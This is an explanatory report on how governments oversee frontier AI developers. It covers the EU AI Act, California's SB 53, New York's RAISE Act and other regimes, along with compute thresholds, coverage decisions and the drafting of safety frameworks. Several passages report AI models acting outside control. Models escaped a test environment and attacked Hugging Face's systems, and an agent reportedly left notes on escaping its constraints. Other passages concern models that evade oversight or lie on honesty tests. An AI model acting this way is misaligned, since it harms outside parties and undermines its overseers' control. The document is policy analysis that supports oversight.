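# Government oversight of frontier AI developers and how the developers comply

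## Which governments oversee frontier AI developers, and under what rules

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments oversee these companies because their models might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might act outside anyone's control. As of early December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea have binding rules in force for such models, and rules in New York and Illinois will take effect in January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom work by agreement with the companies. China also has binding rules, but they apply to services for the public.

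Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) that a draft federal bill for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. California and New York use the same revenue figure for their heaviest duties, so these four companies are a reasonable first guess at who the state laws cover.

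### From pledges to law

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written rules for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. No regulator enforced either promise, so a company that broke one risked little more than harm to its reputation. Later US state laws made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

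California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in a means of full shutdown and undergo an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on evidence of what AI systems can do. A state working group then wrote a report on good regulatory practice, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a less demanding successor, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it a narrower bill that satisfied "some but not all critics". The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, before any American frontier law applied.

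### The regimes one by one

The EU AI Act applies in all member states. Every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable class, must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until a year later, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign and follow it can readily show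 that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign must show this by other means.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Two offices supervise developers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports and periodic summaries of risk from models that developers use internally, and the Attorney General takes violators to court.

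Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text borrows several of California's definitions, but New York differs more in how it implements and enforces the law. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office called DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, will implement the law, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has also opened a registration portal for large developers and founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review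 safety frameworks.

According to The Paypers, Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and imposes duties like California's, plus independent compliance audits. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the annual audits begin in 2028, so the audit duty appears to start a year after the rest. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal channels for reporting risk and protects whistleblowers.

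US federal policy remains voluntary. The White House's National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 makes four pages of recommendations to Congress and neither binds developers nor displaces state law, as the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks under agreements with developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as CAISI's partners. The White House has since issued a June 2026 executive order that bears on government testing, and reached a voluntary agreement with industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Congress may change this voluntary approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,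 Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with binding duties, after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and as of September 2026 it had no comprehensive AI law either, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Its well-regarded AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models when developers allow it. That access also depends on other governments. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the US from new models for a time, but UK AISI had resumed testing by 12 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI systems and that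 independent experts must be able to check developers. He asked the companies themselves only to be transparent, and offered them evaluation by UK AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

A clause in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might add the first compulsory element, though commentators disagree about how much it would compel. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, a column by a security vendor, reads it as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost control of an AI agent, and adds that the minister could not give the Commons an example on the spot. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Both are opinion pieces. The bill was still not law on 1 December, when ITPro, in *AI could soon operate without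 human control, Burnham warns*, called it "upcoming", so for now British oversight depends on developers' consent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It imposes a safety duty on developers of "high-performance" AI, a category defined partly by the amount of computing used in training. These developers must manage risk throughout a model's life and submit safety reports, according to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026). The duty may not have applied to anyone at first, because officials believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, as The Korea Herald reported in *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate and fine only in exceptional cases such as deaths or grave human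 rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박* (2026). OpenAI and Google, however, each had to name a local representative immediately, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The Act seems likely to remain central to Korean policy, because on 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee resolved to amend it and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*.

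China regulates AI by type of service rather than through a single statute. *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*, in The News International, lists provisions on recommendation algorithms from 2021, measures on generative AI from 2023 and a security governance framework from 2025, which is guidance, not law. The 2023 measures contain the rule that matters most to model developers. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative service capable of swaying opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rule chiefly targets content and public order rather than catastrophic risk, the subject of the American state laws.

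| Regime | In force since | Supervisor | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | Binding |
| EU Code | July 2025 (publication) | AI Office | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES and the Attorney General | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | DIGIT and the Attorney General | Binding |
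| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | State authorities, with independent auditors | Binding |
| US federal policy | No frontier statute | CAISI, for testing | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | UK AISI, for testing | Voluntary |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with at least a year of grace | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding |
| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding |

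### Disclosure, reporting, testing and sanction

These regimes combine four tools in different ways. One is disclosure, which requires a developer to document how it handles risk and share the document. In the American states, disclosure is mostly to the public. A large developer publishes a safety framework covering all its work and a transparency report for each new model, which lets researchers and journalists compare its promises with its conduct. California lets developers redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity or national security. Under the EU Code, developers submit the most detailed document, the Model Report, to the AI Office in confidence, so it can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

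After publication, developers must tell a government office within a fixed time if a model causes serious harm or escapes their control in certain ways. Because most of this information comes from the companies, several regimes also accept reports from other people. California's law lets members of the public report incidents to Cal OES, and the AI Office takes complaints from the public and confidential tips from people who work with AI providers.

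In testing, someone other than the developer runs the model to look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Of the oversight tools, testing relies least on the company's own account, but it is also the one governments have made least compulsory. CAISI and UK AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. California requires transparency reports to describe the role of any outside evaluators, but does not require developers to hire them. The audits in Illinois are related to testing but separate, since the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law.

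Unlike the pledges of 2023 and 2024, these rules carry penalties. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to report an incident. New York's Attorney General can sue on similar grounds, according to Governor Hochul's signing announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire). South Korea is more lenient and first orders a company to correct the violation.

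### Why most of the laws do not license models

Most frontier AI laws let the developer decide whether to release a model. The developer writes its own safety framework, applies it to the model, publishes what it found and releases the model if the framework allows. The state checks afterwards whether the developer told the truth and did what it said it would. Under a licensing system, which most countries use for medicines, a company needs an agency's approval before it releases a product, and sometimes before it even begins to make it.

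Lawmakers chose this approach partly because regulators know less than the companies do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in policies that do not work and late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reaches a similar view from the free-market side, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Politics also mattered. SB 1047, which set conditions on training but did not require licenses, was vetoed. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the deployment of models that pose an "unreasonable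 risk of critical harm". The National Law Review's list of duties under the final law consists of publications, filings, assessments and incident reports, and includes no such ban.

Letting developers set their own standards is an obvious weakness. A company that follows a lax framework may well be in better legal standing than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Requirements about what a framework must contain reduce this problem but do not remove it. The EU goes further than the American states because the Act itself obliges providers of the riskiest models to address systemic risks, regardless of what they commit to in their own documents. Even so, providers do not need the AI Office's approval before putting a model on the market.

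Some people want governments to be able to block AI models. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance before certain frontier models are released, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. British and American bills would ban artificial superintelligence, and the American one would add a moratorium until safety regulations exist, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Mondaq thought the British bill unlikely to get far without government backing. Of the rules in force, China's filing requirement probably comes closest to a licence, because a company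 has to satisfy the regulator before it can safely offer a covered service to the public.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both camps could use the incident to support their case. California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year and had not prevented it, but a licence for release might not have prevented it either, because the trouble began in a company's own tests. A licensing office would have needed authority over training and internal use, a much larger power than the one Hassett described. SB 53 covers internal use only by requiring large developers to assess the risk and send the state a summary. Ziosi and her co-authors, who defend the law, write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California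 to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

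## Deciding whether a model and its developer are covered

Which rules apply to a developer depends on how much computing went into the model, how much revenue the company has, whether the model has a link to the jurisdiction, and whether any exception applies. The developer has to estimate the computing early, because an EU duty to notify can arise before training begins.

### Counting the training compute

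EU, California and New York law all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

California and the EU both limit these rules to general-purpose models. In California, a frontier model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, images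 or video normally counts as general-purpose, so its developer has the ordinary EU duties on documentation and copyright.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

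6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If the developer then uses another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26. The model is now a frontier model in both states, because they add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

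The formula counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through only part of the network. If the model in the example had 2 trillion parameters in total and used 400 billion of them for each token, putting the total into the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times too much. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

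A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation. Hardware logs probably give a better estimate for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many long attempts and 6ND covers only the tokens it trains on.

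The European Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they throw away. Providers can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but gives no method of counting.

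The EU guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. The example model is so far over the EU threshold that an error of this size would not change its status there. It could change the model's status in the US, because 30% either side of 9.6 × 10^25 runs from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The California definition includes no tolerance, so a developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that the state laws apply.

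A developer should also count the computing it plans to use. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A developer that plans from the outset to pass that threshold through reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but it puts the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Hardware arithmetic suggests that the second claim is wrong, because 25,000 chips almost reach the threshold in three months and the largest developers have far more chips than that. Such a large error by a major think tank would show how little developers disclose about their training runs.

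### Counting the revenue

In California and New York, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any line of business counts. If the developer in the example earned $80 million in 2026 but belongs to a group that earned $3 billion, it is a large frontier developer throughout 2027. An independent company with the same $80 million would have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

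A company with a big minority investor needs more careful assessment, because the California act does not define "control" and lawyers will have to judge whether the investor has it. So does a young company that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it has many customers. It can build a model as capable as anyone's and stay outside the heavier duties, which begin only in the January after its sales pass $500 million.

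California's $500 million revenue threshold was a political compromise. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists the increase from $100 million among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. New York's legislature had used the cost of computing instead, and Governor Hochul negotiated the switch to revenue so that the two states would match, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a start-up with no sales has the full set of duties once its model qualifies.

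### Establishing the link to the jurisdiction

New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A public chatbot with New York users almost certainly meets this test, and a model that a team in Manhattan helps train may meet it even if the company never releases it. California's act, SB 53, has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and so may reach companies elsewhere.

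EU law applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering the model through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a phone app counts as placing it on the market. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. How far the law applies to models still in testing is less settled.

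A developer can also be covered through sales outside the EU. If an American developer supplies its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in France, the European Commission treats the American developer as the provider, which has to comply. The Canadian company becomes the provider only if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, which it can do in the supply contract.

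### Notifying the Commission and contesting its view

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the amount before training starts. The developer in the example would know while planning that its model will pass the threshold, so the two weeks would start then. The notification states the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Providers file it through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

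The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models of the day, supported by benchmark results or forecasts. This standard rises as the technology improves, so the argument should get easier for models just over the threshold. The provider can't win an exemption by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of compliance. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

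The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's duties then begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that passed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider. In that case, the duties apply from when the model qualified.

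The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a company that departs from them should be ready to defend its reading.

### Looking for exceptions

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California does not. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition seems to have a similar effect. It covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold, which should exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model.

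Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the finished model in the example, the limit would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Few companies use that much compute on a modification, and the European Commission described the rule in 2025 as mainly forward-looking. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the limit in the example. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure. If it exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model, it takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

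Providers of open-source models are partly exempt from the EU's rules. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, offer the model free of charge and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that requires large companies to seek separate permission does not qualify. The exemption removes some documentation duties but not those on copyright and training data, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

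Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so updates to an older model may also get the extra time. The EU postponed several other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

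### Recording the decision

The developer should write its reasoning down in a coverage memorandum for each model. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions and uncertainty behind a compute estimate, and a memorandum written at the time is better evidence of good faith than an explanation composed after a regulator calls. It should include:

- the compute estimate, with the method, the items left out and the planned later training;
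- the previous year's revenue for the developer and each affiliate;
- where the company trains, offers and uses the model, and any markets it has excluded by contract;
- the exceptions it relies on, and the events that would reopen the decision.

The last item is easy to neglect because an engineering team could start a round of reinforcement learning without telling the lawyers. One such round changed the example model's status in two states. A running total of each model's training compute, with a warning set well below 10^26 operations, would prevent a model from crossing the threshold unnoticed. In New York, a mistake about coverage could also lead to a fine. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, and Morrison Foerster reports a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one.

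### Does training compute measure the right thing?

Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and everyone can apply the same cutoff. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the European Commission calls it imperfect.

Efficiency gains make a fixed computing threshold less accurate in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can pass the threshold, including many that are well behind the leaders. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries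 will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve local firms. That would reduce the excess of covered models, but it would also exclude more of the capable models trained with less computing.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is a more specific gap. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the data takes about 8 × 10^24 more, at two operations per parameter per token. Under the EU's counting rules the total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 line, because the computing that trained the large model does not count. If the developer had generated twice as much text and discarded half, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25 and the student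 would be over the line. Whether the student crosses the line therefore has little to do with how dangerous it is. New York's original text expressly covered distilled models, as Jones Walker describes, but the amended definition that Morrison Foerster sets out relies on the 10^26 line.

The count of training computing excludes inference-time computing, which a model uses while working on an answer. A model that can reason for hours, or run in many copies at once, may do things it could not do in a single quick reply. Two models with the same training total can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on how much computing their users can afford and what other software they connect to the model.

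### Capability and company size as alternatives

A law could instead cover models based on what they can do. It might apply once tests show that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, however little computing its training took. This is the most direct approach, and the EU already uses a version of it. The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption about capability, and the Commission can designate models below it. US government testing also covers models based on capability, using a classified test to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".

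Nobody can run a capability test until the model exists, so the risks of training and early internal use would arise before the developer knew whether the law applied. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to try very hard. Capability testing therefore seems better for catching models that a compute threshold misses than as the only test.

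Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company rather than the model. Their law would apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too fast for rules about each one. The approach also suits risks not tied to any single model, such as sabotage of safety systems by an employee or theft of valuable training methods. Coverage would depend on company-wide spending, so it would not matter whether a system's abilities came from training, distillation or inference.

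A coverage test based on research spending could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Efficiency gains and distillation make this more likely over time, and they also weaken compute thresholds. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Spending is also open to dispute, because a company can move costs between affiliates or argue about what counts as AI research. Even so, a research spending test would be better than the revenue test now in force, because it would cover well-funded companies with few customers.

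These approaches can be combined, as in California, which uses both a compute test and a revenue test. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. AGORA's copy of the act lists what the department must weigh, including whether developers can tell before training that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute tests do well on the first two but badly on verification, while capability tests do poorly on all three. Any change will be slower than in the EU, where the Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The California bill once let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

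## Writing a safety framework and keeping to it

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. New York will require the same from January 2027. Unlike the Seoul pledges of 2024, these laws let a state attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own framework. Developers therefore have to write each sentence of the framework both as an instruction to staff and as a promise that a court could enforce.

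### What a framework must contain

California and New York list the same ten subjects.

| Subject | What the developer needs to settle |
|---|---|
| Standards | Which national, international and industry standards it builds in |
| Thresholds | Which abilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and how it tests for them |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards follow from the test results |
| Decisions | How it reviews tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company |
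| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards |
| Updates | What prompts a revision, and when a changed model needs a new transparency report |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff |
| Incidents | How it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out the rest |
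| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight |

The wording differs slightly between the two states. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A company that sells in both states would be wise to write its framework to meet New York's wording.

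Neither state sets the thresholds or chooses the safeguards. Both define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step seems to fall outside this definition. A framework that covers such attacks goes further than the states require.

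Internal use became a more important subject in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and that one of the models was unreleased. A letter that state attorneys general then sent to the company, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), relays press reports that an AI agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some tests. A useful framework would name who receives a warning like that and who can stop the test.

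Developers that sign the EU Code take on more. They promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the commitment as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so they cannot choose an easy standard and keep to it. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American definition includes nothing equivalent to manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

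For each risk, a signatory sets acceptance criteria, which are the conditions under which it will treat the remaining risk as tolerable. These criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead. The framework must also name who is responsible for managing each risk and who oversees that work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

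A developer can use one safety framework for both the EU and California. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that marks which clauses come from the EU Code, which come from SB 53, and which METR added as good practice.

### From a clause to a release decision

An invented clause about hacking shows how a commitment works in practice:

> Before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, we will have it attack 20 simulated corporate networks. If it takes control of five or more without human help, we will not release it until our cyber safeguards have withstood an attack by a separate team.

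The safety team runs this test on the version the company plans to release. It gives the model the tools a capable attacker would have and switches off the training or filters that make it refuse. Without these steps, the model might score low only because the team did not test it thoroughly.

Chance also affects the score. A model that can defeat a quarter of networks like these on average should defeat five of the 20, but if each attempt is independent, it will defeat four or fewer about 41% of the time and appear safe. If the company acts at three networks instead of five, the chance of missing such a model falls to about 9%. A threshold therefore needs a safety margin below the level that the company fears.

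If the model takes seven networks, the company has to apply its safeguards. These might include filters that block requests for help with attacks, identity checks for security professionals who need fewer restrictions, tighter protection of the model's weights and closer monitoring of how staff use it. A separate team tries to defeat these safeguards. The head of safety then makes a written recommendation, and a named executive decides. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

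To prove later that it kept the commitment, the company should have a file that contains:

- the exact model version, the test settings and the full logs;
- the score, with an estimate of its uncertainty;
- the report of the team that attacked the safeguards, and the repairs that followed;
- the recommendation, any dissent and the signed decision, all dated before release.

### How vague and over-precise promises cause trouble

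A vaguer clause might promise "appropriate safeguards for models with significant cyber capabilities". Staff could not tell from that wording when to act, and an executive in a hurry could decide that the model's capabilities were not significant. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

Vague wording can hurt the company as well, because outsiders may read it more strictly than the company does. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first replied that the updated mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its evaluations of that model applied, and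 later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these cases, so hers is a critic's account, but a numerical trigger would have left much less room for dispute.

Anthropic had a milder problem with an ambiguous threshold, which concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less if computing power is the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of revisions that it meant the pace of capability improvement and rewrote the passage in April.

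Very precise promises pose a different problem, because a developer may fail to meet their exact terms. An early version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and said that the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months. The lapse was harmless and the policy was voluntary, but if a large developer put the same deadline in its statutory framework today, missing it by three days would be a failure to comply. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a safety margin mentioned in its policy, because its techniques could not measure the margin with confidence.

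xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear limit, as Gallagher recounts. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number was exact, but the company had not settled which models it covered. A later xAI model scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a single result of 49% says little about which side of the limit the model is on.

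A good clause fixes the level of danger, the models it covers, the person who decides and the consequence, because commercial pressure is likely to weaken these terms. It can give the company more freedom to choose the test, provided the company has to record why any replacement is at least as demanding.

### Revising and redacting the framework

In both states, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Neither act defines "material", requires a regulator to approve changes, or forbids a company from weakening its rules. The wording also appears to let a developer loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change a few weeks later. Anthropic follows a stricter practice for its voluntary policy, publishing each new version and a log of changes by the day the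 version takes effect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, a problem that the duty to give reasons addresses. Without a change log or reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Under the EU Code, a signatory keeps a change log and gives the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

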